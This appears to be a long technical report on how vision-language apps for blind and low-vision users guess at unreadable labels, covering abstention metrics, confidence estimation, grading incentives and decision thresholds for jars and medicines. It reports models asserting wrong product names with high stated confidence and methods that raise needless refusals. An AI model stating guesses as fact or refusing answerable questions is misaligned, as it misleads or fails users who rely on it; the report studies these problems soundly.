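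On the supposedly unanswerable questions, 62% of the experts' replies contained an answer and 56% contained an admission of failure. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the replies, or about 41, contained both. Those replies are among the 131 counted as refusals, not the 99 counted as answers.

Other researchers count the same kind of reply as an answer, not a refusal. In a test on photos of food, *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) scored a reply as an answer if it named a specific dish, even when it expressed uncertainty. "Possibly pasta sauce, but I can't read the label" would be a refusal under one rule and an answer under the other. Two studies can therefore report very different recall for models that behave the same way.

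Neither rule distinguishes a hedged guess from an unhedged one. Suppose two apps each see 100 jars with unreadable labels. Both decline to identify 60 jars and name a product for the other 40, getting 24 wrong. The first app states its guesses as fact ("This is pasta sauce"), while the second hedges them ("possibly pasta sauce"). Both would have an abstention recall of 60%, but only the second would have warned users that it might be wrong about those 24 jars.

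### Newer models on VizWiz photos

Zhang and colleagues also ran nine open models on 512 VizWiz questions, of which 166 were labeled "unanswerable". They list detailed results for five, all small enough to run on a single graphics card. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for models given no special instruction to decline.

| Model | Times declined | Justified refusals | Unanswerable questions answered |
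| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 42 | 39 | 127 of 166 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 49 | 42 | 124 of 166 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 19 | 18 | 148 of 166 |
| InternVL3.5 | 19 | 18 | 148 of 166 |
| Qwen3-VL | 28 | 27 | 139 of 166 |

These models were nearly always right when they declined to answer, but they still answered between 75% and 89% of the unanswerable questions. As before, a majority verdict decided which questions counted as unanswerable, so some of those answers may have been reasonable. Even so, the expert describers answered only 43% of the unanswerable questions in their sample without admitting failure. The newer Qwen3-VL answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL did, but it declined fewer of the unanswerable ones.

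The main purpose of the study was to make models decline more often while still basing their answers on the photo. One version of its method computes the model's prediction for the next word under three conditions: with the photo and an instruction to abstain when unsure, with the photo but without the instruction, and without the photo. It starts from the first prediction and, where the model is unsure, adds a multiple of the second minus the third. This favors words that the photo supports over words that the model would have produced without it.

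With this method, Qwen3-VL declined 217 questions instead of 28. Justified refusals rose from 27 to 129, and needless ones from 1 to 88. The model's score still improved on a measure that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. Whether users would consider this an improvement depends on how they feel about the needless refusals. On the food photos, changing only the wording of the instruction moved a model's combined score for correct answers and justified refusals by as much as 9.3 percentage points.

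*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) measures guessing more directly, though with ordinary photos instead of blind people's. The researchers covered an object with a black box and asked models whether it was in the picture. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes 96% of the time when the object was visible and still did so 74% of the time when it was hidden. That inference is often sensible, since a photo of a baseball game probably does include a glove, but the model answered with a plain yes, as if the object were in view. When the researchers replaced the object with something unrelated, six models still reported the original object in 27% to 63% of cases.

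They also offered the models an "unknown" option. With no image at all, six of the seven models never chose it. When heavy noise covered the image, Gemma and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80% of the time, but none of the others chose it more than 16% of the time. So some models can choose "unknown" when a picture is obviously ruined, but that doesn't guarantee they will when it is missing, let alone when a label is slightly too blurred to read.

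None of these studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may well do better. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026) came closest by including Gemini 3.1 Pro in a test of whether models can tell what is visible in a photo, such as the text on a sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with the much older GPT-4o. But every question that counted toward the main score had a definite answer, so the result does not show how often either model guesses when it should decline.

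### How a team can test its own system

Published rates are a poor guide to any particular app because the model, instructions and photos all differ. A small test of the app itself is more informative, and it can avoid the weakness of VizWiz by using products whose identity is known.

1. Ask blind and low-vision people to photograph products that the team has on record, with their own phones and in their own homes. Keep the bad photos. For each product, include at least one photo with a readable label and one without. Tripathi built photo pairs in a similar way, by shooting a scene again after a single change, such as moving closer to a sign. If the app names the brand with equal assurance in both photos, it is probably guessing in one of them.
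2. Show each photo to at least three people who don't know the product. Have them write down the most specific name the photo supports, and the reason they can't be more specific (blur, darkness, something in the way, a label outside the frame). Keep all their replies, because a two-to-one split is useful information that a majority vote throws away.
3. Run the app exactly as users get it, with the same hidden instructions, and in every language it supports. Put each photo through several times, since the reply may change from one run to the next.
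4. Have two people sort the replies by wording alone, without seeing the photos, into flat assertions, hedged guesses, broad descriptions and abstentions. If a reply contains both a guess and an admission that the label is unreadable, count it as a hedged guess and note the admission separately. If it is certain about the brand but unsure about the flavor, sort the two claims separately.
5. Check each claim against the record of what the product was, and report the four responses separately.

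| Response | When the label is readable | When it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat assertion | Share that are correct | Share that are wrong |
| Hedged guess | Share that hedge something plainly legible | Share of guesses that are correct |
| Broad description | Share that omit a legible detail | Share that are true |
| Abstention | Share of readable photos declined | Share that give the right reason |

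For safety, the first figure to check is the share of photos with unreadable labels for which the model says something wrong about the label without hedging. This figure should be reported separately from any overall score, where many easy successes could hide it. Because one wrong dosage matters more than many wrong soup flavors, errors about medicines and allergens also need their own count.

A hundred unreadable photos are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to compare two similar systems. If a system states something wrong as fact for 10 of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. The team should keep the photos private, so that they don't end up in a model's training data, and run the test again whenever the model or its instructions change.

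## How a system can tell that it is guessing

A test like this gives an app's average error rate, but the person holding the jar needs to know whether one particular answer is likely to be right. The app has no record of what the jar contains, so it must estimate its confidence from the model's behavior. It can check the probabilities the model assigned to its words, run the same question several times and compare the answers, have the model rate its confidence as a number, or hide part of the picture and see whether the answer changes. Any of these methods can give high confidence to a wrong answer.

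### The probabilities behind the words

Suppose a VLM has written "This is a jar of" and gives "pasta" a 60% chance of being the next word, "salsa" 25% and "jam" 15%. If it chooses "pasta," the simplest measure of its confidence is that word's probability, 60%.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. With p as the probability of each possible word, the formula is:

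H = −Σ p log₂ p

For the jar, the entropy is 1.35 bits. If the label were clear and the probabilities were 98%, 1% and 1%, the entropy would be 0.16 bits. It reaches zero when one word has all the probability.

Most names are longer than one word. For these, Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, use a length-normalized probability, where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each one given those before it:

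c = exp((1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

If "pasta" has a probability of 0.60 and "sauce" has a 0.95 probability of following it, the probability of the whole name is 0.60 × 0.95, or 0.57. The length-normalized figure is 0.75, because the more predictable second word raises the average. The distortion grows with the length of the text. In "This is a jar of pasta sauce on a kitchen shelf," if every word except "pasta" has a probability of 0.99, the average for the sentence is about 0.95. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) averages entropy over a whole response, which has the same drawback. An app checking whether it is guessing about the jar's contents should measure only the words that name them.

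Word probabilities can also be too low. A model might identify something as pasta sauce but split its probability among "pasta," "marinara" and "spaghetti." Each word would then look doubtful, although all three mean much the same thing here.

### Ten answers about one jar

Repeated sampling gets around the problem of synonyms. Instead of always taking the likeliest word, the model picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so its answers can differ from one run to the next. Ten runs on the jar might produce these:

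| Answer | Times | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasta sauce | 3 | Pasta sauce |
| Marinara sauce | 2 | Pasta sauce |
| Spaghetti sauce | 1 | Pasta sauce |
| Salsa | 2 | Salsa |
| Chunky salsa | 1 | Salsa |
| Strawberry jam | 1 | Jam |

The most common wording appears in three of the ten answers. When the answers are grouped by meaning, six are pasta sauce, three are salsa and one is jam, and the entropy falls from 2.45 bits to 1.30.

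Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the model answers "pasta sauce" in six of them, its true rate of giving that answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. More samples would narrow the range, but they take time and money.

Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. If "a tomato product" is specific enough, nine of the ten answers above agree. Sanogo and Ardiccioni avoid sorting answers into fixed groups. They use software to score how similar each later answer is to the first, then subtract the average score from 1 to get the uncertainty. If the first answer was "pasta sauce" and the software scored a match as 1 and anything else as 0, the ten answers would give an uncertainty of 0.4. Real similarity scores can also fall between 0 and 1, and "90% lean beef" and "93% lean beef" might score as nearly identical.

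Checking whether a model's answers agree cannot catch a mistake the model makes every time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple version of this check on 4,326 factual questions without pictures. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. The system kept the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

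| Model | Correct without check | Correct with check | Wrong without check | Wrong with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed many errors, along with some correct answers. But of the answers that passed, about 13% of Gemini's and 37% of Claude's were still wrong.

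Failures on photos can be just as persistent. In the food test by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL failed to name the dish in any of ten attempts for at least 364 of 2,424 photos, and InternVL3.5 for at least 1,075. If the ten wrong answers differ, that is a useful warning, but if they all name the same wrong dish, the measured agreement is 100% and gives no warning.

### The confidence a model states

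An app can also prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any model that accepts text, even if the company running it does not reveal word probabilities.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested whether the number falls as a picture gets worse. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photos, in eight steps from 250 meters of visibility down to about 2 meters, and drew a red box on top of the fog to mark one object in each photo. Five small open models had to identify the marked object from four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

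Light fog did little harm. Qwen3-VL-2B got 99% right on clear photos and 97% at 62.5 meters. It then fell to 74% at 15.6 meters and to 25% at 3.9 meters. In the thickest fog, every model did about as well as it did on a blank gray image:

| Model | Correct | Average word probability | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% |
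| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | No usable number |

Telling Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear did not help. In the thickest fog, the average number it gave went up to 96%.

Qwen3-VL-2B's word probability was a useful measure of confidence while some of the picture was still visible. AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a coin flip would score 50%. Word probability scored 98% at 62.5 meters, 89% at 15.6 meters and 53% in the thickest fog. A separate check for blur or darkness could catch the worst pictures, where the model's own confidence is useless.

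Fauzan and Surya also tried adding a fifth option. At 7.8 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of the questions, but "I don't know" for only 53%. The wording made almost no difference for Gemma. SmolVLM2 chose "I cannot tell" for 96% of the questions about perfectly clear photos, so the option was useless as a warning for that model.

The form of the question mattered even more. When asked whether the boxed object was, say, a bus, the other four models chose "I cannot tell" at most 10% of the time at 7.8 meters. In the thickest fog they nearly always answered "no." Someone who asks "Is this pasta sauce?" about an unreadable jar could get the same "no" and conclude that the app had read the label and found something else.

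These were small models, with 2 to 5 billion parameters, and the fog was artificial. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested larger commercial models on a problem that can occur with ordinary phone photos. Online services often shrink a large photo before the model receives it. Newer Claude models, for example, get a 4000 by 3000 pixel photo at about 2212 by 1659. If the jar is one of many on a shelf, its label may be readable in the original but not in the smaller version.

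Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, each with the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell." They then cut the photos into as many as nine tiles and asked again. If a model was right with the tiles but wrong with the whole photo, the detail had probably been lost. This is how the models had answered those questions when they saw the whole photo:

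| Model | "Not enough detail" | Wrong, stated confidence below 70 | Wrong, stated confidence 70 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

All four models declined about half the time. The Claude models usually gave a low confidence number when they guessed wrong, while the Gemini models never did. So a low number from Claude was a useful warning, but an app using Gemini could not count on getting one.

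The result comes from one prompt, with every model on a low reasoning setting, so it may not hold for other uses of the same models. The multiple-choice format probably mattered too. When the task was to copy out a printed five-character code that was far too small to read, no model got one right, but their responses rarely included a claim to have read one. Vohra and Xu suggest that multiple choice encourages guessing because it always offers a plausible answer.

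In the code test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave high confidence for 98% of the unreadable codes, but they were confident that the code could not be read. An app that kept only the confidence number would mistake a correct abstention for a confident reading.

An unsure reply is also a reason to look closer. When the app sent tiles only after Claude Sonnet 5.5 had declined or given a low confidence score, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.9%, close to the 83.5% it reached when it always sent them. With the Gemini models, this rule missed about half of the lost details, and Vohra and Xu recommend always zooming in. For a jar on a crowded shelf, the app could crop the photo to the label and ask again before it guesses.

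### Hiding the evidence

If the model read "pasta sauce" off the label, blurring the label should change its answer. If the answer stays the same, the name came from something else, such as the color of the contents or the model's prior expectations.

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, turns this idea into a number. Software finds the part of the picture the question is about and blurs it. The method then compares the model's next-word probabilities before the blur (p) and after it (q):

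VSI = Σ p log(p/q)

The formula for the Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) uses natural logarithms. Suppose the jar's label is clear, and blurring it lowers the probability of pasta sauce from 98% to 60% and raises salsa from 1% to 25% and jam from 1% to 15%. The index is then 0.42. If the label was already unreadable and more blur doesn't change the probabilities, the index is zero.

Genpei Zhang ran the test on six open models with three sets of questions about what pictures show. Depending on the model and the question set, the index was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions. The models still made some use of the pictures. In a check on 200 questions with Qwen3-VL, blurring the whole picture left only 6% of the questions below 0.05.

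In 83 of the cases where the blur had hardly affected Qwen3-VL's answer, a simple classifier could tell the blurred picture from the original 72% to 79% of the time using the output of each model's vision encoder. The encoders' output therefore contained information about the blur, but the models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of those cases.

Genpei Zhang shows six questions that three models all got wrong with word probabilities above 99%, and blurring the relevant region of the image barely changed the probabilities. Some answers denied that a plainly visible object was there, and others got a color wrong. Word probability can't be used to detect such errors, because these answers have some of the model's highest word probabilities.

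But most unmoved answers are right. On questions about whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL was wrong in 10.5% of cases in the fifth with the lowest index and in none in the fifth with the highest. An app that withheld every answer in the lowest fifth would withhold about nine correct answers for each error it caught. On another set of questions the pattern reversed, and the error rate rose from 15% in the lowest fifth to 25% in the highest.

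Genpei Zhang compared the index with word probability on 18 combinations of model and question set. Word probability predicted errors best in ten, a mixture of signals that included the index in seven, and the index alone in one. The index did better on some harder problems. On science questions with diagrams, its AUROC for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was 87%, but that result comes from only 46 questions.

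The method also has trouble with "What is this?", the question blind users ask most. To find the region to blur, the software takes the main noun from the question, such as "spoon." "What is this?" names no object, so the software may have to blur the whole picture, which changes almost any answer.

*HalluPrism* reruns the question on blurred, cropped, darkened and noisy versions of the picture and on a blank image, then asks the model to check its answer against the picture. Each answer takes seven or eight runs of the model. On VizWiz questions, a classifier trained on the resulting scores recognized failures better than one that used only word probability, with an AUROC of 82% against 71%. But when Prakash and colleagues used simple formulas to lower the model's confidence according to the scores, the adjusted confidence could be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An app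 that uses these scores therefore needs labeled examples to learn from.

Telling a model to reason again can make it less accurate. On questions about where objects were in relation to each other, a general instruction to reason lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 87.4% to 76.2%. When Prakash and colleagues used the scores to choose a more specific instruction, such as rechecking left and right, accuracy was 87.6%.

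### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's guess of "pasta sauce" has a 60% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers choose among models partly by such scores, so they tend to favor models that guess.

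The 2026 version of the argument compares two OpenAI models on one set of factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns this on average:

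p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains by guessing only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. For a jar that has a 60% chance of holding pasta sauce, the rule works out like this:

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
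| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Which threshold suits a jar depends on what a mistake would cost the person who asked.

Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on the same four models that took the two-answer test. The models abstained more at higher stated thresholds, but not enough. Without the two-answer check, all four scored below zero at the 75% and 90% thresholds, so they would have done better by declining every question. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every threshold. The check had lowered their accuracy under ordinary grading, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

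The rule counts every answer as right, wrong or an abstention, so it has no category for a hedge such as "possibly pasta sauce." Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests should be able to handle phrases such as "I would guess."

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that when developers train a model by rewarding it only for right answers, the model often becomes less well calibrated and gives more wrong answers in other areas. The paper proposes having the model state its confidence and adding a penalty, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that wrongly names pasta sauce with 95% confidence loses 0.90 points, but at 60% confidence it loses only 0.36. If it is right 60% of the time, saying 60% gives it the smallest average penalty. This training doesn't stop a model from guessing, but it does reward the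 model for stating its confidence accurately.

Human ratings may add to the problem. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, plausibly but without measurements, that the model will learn to make up details if those ratings favor length and confidence over accuracy.

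The evidence for this second cause seems to be only indirect. For example, Huh and colleagues found that blind and low-vision raters thought detailed answers were more likely to be correct and uncertain ones less likely. A convincing experiment would be to train the same VLM twice, once on ratings from people who could check the picture and once on ratings from people who couldn't, and compare how often each version names a product whose label is unreadable.

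### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to abstain, or they can change how it picks its words, but both approaches usually lead to fewer correct answers. In the VizWiz test by Zhang and colleagues, the method that made Qwen3-VL decline far more often also lowered its score for correct answers from 37.5 to 27.6 out of 100. For the older Qwen2.5-VL, that score fell from 26.3 to 11.9.

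Jinyuan Zhang's *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes ReFrain, a method that limits how many correct answers a system loses by abstaining. ReFrain adds a small classifier without changing the answering model. The classifier uses the model's scores for the first word of its answer to estimate how likely it is that the question can be answered. If the estimate is below a cut-off, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above." The developer sets the cut-off on a separate set of questions so that the number of correct answers lost there stays within a chosen limit.

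The main test used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, already trained to answer this kind of question. The test had 5,626 answerable multiple-choice questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 54.6% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed when setting the cut-off | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
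| ReFrain, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same classifier, default cut-off | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, which adds a signal for how well picture and text match | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training on examples of refusal | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

Three of these rows use the same classifier with different cut-offs. Catching 92% of the unanswerable questions instead of 74% meant losing 290 more correct answers. Net accuracy would hide some of these losses. EmbLoRA lost 62 correct answers, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.37 percentage points because it also corrected 41 wrong ones. Correctly identifying one person's soup does not help another person whose app can no longer identify their medicine.

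ReFrain was not always the best choice. On a second set of pictures, with 912 answerable questions, its 0.5% version declined 66% of the unanswerable questions and lost no correct answers. Ordinary refusal training declined about 71%, and it lost four correct answers but corrected five wrong ones.

The questions in these tests were unanswerable because the right option was missing or the question did not fit the options or the picture, not because a label was blurred. The cut-off also depends on the model and the questions used to set it, so a team using ReFrain for jars would have to set it again with phone photos of real products.

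## Choosing between a guess, a broader description and no answer

Even with a good estimate of its confidence, an app still has to decide what to tell the person. Sixty percent confidence may be enough to name a jar of sauce but far too low to name a bottle of pills. The decision also depends on how much the right name or a vaguer description would help, and how much harm a wrong name could do.

### When a guess pays

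A simple rule needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the guess is right
- V, the value to the reader of the right name
- v, the value of a true broad description
- L, the harm done by a wrong name

Suppose that, for someone making dinner, the right name for the jar is worth 10, "a jar with red contents" is worth 4, and a wrong name is worth −2. These numbers and all the values below are only illustrations, and only their proportions matter.

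The app could replace the broad description with the guess and say "pasta sauce." On average, that is worth:

pV − (1 − p)L

The broad description is worth v every time, so the guess does better when:

p > (v + L)/(V + L)

For the jar, the threshold is 6/12, or 50%.

The app could also keep the broad description and add the guess: "a jar with red contents, possibly pasta sauce." If the guess is right, the reader gets V. If it is wrong, the reader suffers the harm but still has the true description, so the average value is:

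pV + (1 − p)(v − L)

This beats the broad description alone when:

p > L/(V − v + L)

For the jar, that is 2/8, or 25%. A guess that accompanies a description of what is visible therefore needs half as much confidence as a guess given alone.

Giving no answer is worth zero on this scale, so a true broad description is better if it has any value. The description may have very little value for someone who is already holding the jar, which strengthens the case for guessing. If it is worth 1 instead of 4, the thresholds fall to 25% for a guess on its own and 18% for an added one.

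### Why medicines are different

Suppose the person is holding a medicine bottle. They might take the wrong drug if the name is wrong, so we set the harm of a wrong name at 100 and leave the other values the same. The threshold for a guess on its own rises to 104/110, or about 95%. For an added guess it is 100/106, or about 94%.

| Response | Jar, 60% sure | Medicine, 60% sure | Medicine, 97% sure |
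| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad description | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Guess alone | 5.2 | −34.0 | 6.7 |
| Broad description plus guess | 6.8 | −32.4 | 6.8 |

Adding the guess to the description scores (1 − p)v more than replacing the description with the guess, because the reader still has a true description when the guess is wrong. For the jar, that gain is 1.6 points, which is enough to matter. For the medicine at 60%, it is also 1.6 points, but the expected harm of a wrong name is 40, and knowing that the bottle contains white tablets does little to help someone who has swallowed the wrong ones.

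The advantage of adding a guess shrinks steadily as the harm grows:

| Harm of a wrong name | Threshold for a guess alone | Threshold for an added guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 70% | 62.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.3% |

The first row roughly describes someone scrolling past a stranger's photo. Even then, listening to a guess takes time, so an app that offered every guess with a 1% chance of being right would soon become tiresome.

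A medicine label also carries several facts that all have to be right. If an app has a 97% chance of reading each of the name, strength and expiration date correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 91%, which is below the threshold even though each reading meets it. The strength is especially doubtful because VisionPal's errors included confusing 100 mg with 200 mg, and a wrong number sounds as natural as the right one.

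### Where the rule can fail

The lower threshold for an added guess depends on the reader remembering both the description and the guess. People who heard CaptionBot's disclaimers still often built a story around the wrong caption. If a reader hears "a jar with red contents, possibly pasta sauce" and remembers only "pasta sauce," the added guess has the same effect as a guess alone, and the jar's threshold returns to 50%. If half of readers remember only the guess, the threshold is 40%.

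A hedge that readers do heed lowers the threshold for guessing, because it reduces the harm of a wrong guess. Suppose nine in ten people who hear "possibly ibuprofen" check with someone before taking a tablet. The expected harm of a wrong name falls from 100 to 10, and the threshold for an added guess falls from 94% to 62.5%. This calculation favors guessing too much, because checking takes effort and a person who has to ask a neighbor anyway gains little from the guess. Until a developer has measured how often people really check, it is safer to set the threshold for medicines as if the hedge did nothing.

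Errors in p also matter more when the stakes are high. Suppose an app claims 60% confidence in its guesses about jars but is right only 40% of the time. Saying "pasta sauce" alone is then worth 2.8, less than the broad description, so it is a bad choice. Adding the guess to the broad description is still worth 5.2, so that remains a good choice despite the large error. With the medicine, a small error is enough to make adding the name a bad choice. An app that claims 97% confidence but is right 90% of the time expects to gain by adding the name, but the answer is actually worth −0.6.

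Few developers could detect a gap like that from a small test. To establish that an app is right 94% of the time, give or take two points, a team would need to check about 540 medicine guesses made at that level of confidence against the real products. Word probabilities and stated confidence can be poor guides to accuracy on unclear pictures, so a team without that evidence has no good reason to let its app guess at medicines.

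The app may also not know the stakes, such as whether the person has an allergy. Suppose that for five in every hundred people who ask about a jar of sauce, a wrong name does 100 points of harm, and for the rest it does 2. The average harm is 6.9, which raises the threshold for adding a guess from 25% to 53%. A guess with a 60% chance of being right still meets that threshold, but on average each of the 95 people gains 2.8 points and each of the other five loses 36.4. The total is positive only because many small conveniences outweigh a few serious injuries, and many people would reject that trade-off. A developer can avoid it by letting users record an allergy, or by treating any question about ingredients as high-stakes.

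Finally, the rule assumes that withholding a guess is safe. Someone with a headache and two similar bottles may pick one whether or not the app helps. If they pick at random, that choice is worth −45 on the same scale, while a guess from the app with a 90% chance of being right is worth −1. The app would then leave the person worse off by declining than by guessing. This is a real objection to a blanket ban on naming medicines, but it applies only when the person has no better option, which an app can seldom know. Another photo, a pharmacist or a sighted volunteer would usually be better than either.

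### How specific to be

The choice so far has been between one name and one broad description, but most objects can be described at many levels. The app might name the brand, the type of product, the family of products it belongs to, or only the container. Take the jar again, and suppose there is a 20% chance that the app's best guess at the brand is right:

| Description | Chance that it is true |
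| --- | --- |
| A particular brand of pasta sauce | 20% |
| Pasta sauce | 60% |
| A tomato product | 85% |
| A jar with red contents | Almost 100% |

The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold, then start with the brand and move down the table to the first description that meets it. A threshold of 50% gives "pasta sauce," 80% gives "a tomato product," and 95% gives "a jar with red contents."

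People face the same choice when they estimate a number. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, they asked participants to rank estimates by preference, so their work covers people who receive estimates as well as people who make them. This matters for image descriptions because a describer who wants to avoid errors and a reader who wants to learn something may prefer different levels of detail.

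Sometimes no answer is both likely enough to be right and informative enough to be useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied how people choose the precision of their answers when they are free to be as vague as they like. In their model, people want an answer to meet both standards, but someone who knows little cannot find one, because any answer vague enough to be safe is too vague to be worth giving. People in that position often gave an answer more precise than their confidence justified. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid the conflict.

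Abstaining is therefore useful even though a vague but true answer is nearly always available. If a person asks which flavor of soup this is and the app is confident only that it is a can, "I can't read the flavor" is a better reply than "a metal can" because it tells the person that the question is still open. The experiments tested people answering from memory, so they do not show that a VLM behaves the same way, but a developer who instructs a model to always be informative risks the same mistake.

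### Backing off in image recognition

Computer vision researchers worked on this problem before VLMs existed. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) starts with an ordinary image classifier, which must pick one specific category however unsure it is. The method arranges the categories in a hierarchy, so that a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and, at the top, an "entity." Any true label counts as correct, but a more specific one earns a larger reward. The goal is to maximize the reward while keeping accuracy above a chosen level, such as 90%.

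The reward is the amount of uncertainty a label removes, measured in bits. If there are N specific categories and a label covers n of them, the reward for a correct answer is:

r = log₂ N − log₂ n

A wrong answer earns nothing. The system adds up the probabilities of the specific categories to get the probability of each broader one. It then picks the label with the highest value of:

(r + λ) × probability

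The number λ (lambda) is a bonus for any correct label, whether specific or broad. When λ is zero, the system maximizes the expected information. As λ grows, the differences in reward between labels matter less, and the system increasingly favors labels that are more likely to be correct. Deng and colleagues' algorithm, DARTS, tries different values of λ on labeled pictures until the share of correct answers meets the target.

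The jar makes a small example. Suppose it could hold any of eight products, of which four are red and two of those are tomato products. "Pasta sauce" then earns 3 bits, "a tomato product" 2 and "something red" 1. With the same probabilities as before, the scores are:

| λ | Pasta sauce (60%) | A tomato product (85%) | Something red (100%) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.00 | Pasta sauce |
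| 1 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 2.00 | A tomato product |
| 5 | 4.80 | 5.95 | 6.00 | Something red |

Deng and colleagues tested the method, DARTS, on pictures from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. A classifier that always chose one of 1,000 specific categories was right 41.5% of the time. DARTS was right 70.5% of the time, even with no requirement to be more accurate. It also conveyed slightly more correct information, because it avoided names it would probably get wrong.

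When the researchers required 90% accuracy, DARTS gave a specific name for 28% of the pictures, a broader category for 55%, and "entity," which amounts to abstaining, for 17%. With 7,404 specific categories, the figures were 19%, 64% and 17%. Broader categories therefore made up more than half the answers in both cases. A system that could only name the exact object or decline would have had to decline for many pictures that could still be usefully described. In one example, the ordinary classifier called a corgi a golden retriever, and DARTS called it a dog.

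DARTS also outperformed simply choosing the most specific label that clears a threshold. When the researchers removed a breed of dog or a type of vehicle from the training pictures, the ordinary classifier could not name it, but DARTS often found the right broader category. An app is in much the same position when it has to describe a new store-brand sauce.

The results come from classifiers that are very old, and the 90% figure is an average over all the pictures. A system could reach it while being right about nearly every dog and wrong about a third of the medicines. The method also counts every error equally, so calling pasta sauce "salsa" counts as much as mistaking one drug for another. Deng and colleagues allow developers to replace information with a different measure of reward, which could reflect what users need to know, but developers would have to add a measure of harm separately.

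*Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (Iqbal, 2019) describes a network trained to choose directly how specific a category to report for an image or video. The paper reports better results than earlier methods.

A VLM can write anything instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. An app can still build a rough hierarchy by grouping repeated answers, then choose between levels such as "pasta sauce" and "a tomato product." A model may also give a broader description without this hierarchy, as GPT-4.1 did when it called a can of Manwich a tomato-based product.

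A broader description is more likely to be true, but it is not always safer. If the app cannot tell whether a bottle holds ibuprofen or acetaminophen, "a pain reliever" covers both. But a person whose doctor has told them to avoid ibuprofen might hear that and take a tablet. For medicines, the app should skip categories like "pain reliever" and give a description nobody would act on, such as "a bottle of tablets with a label I can't read."

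### What developers have published

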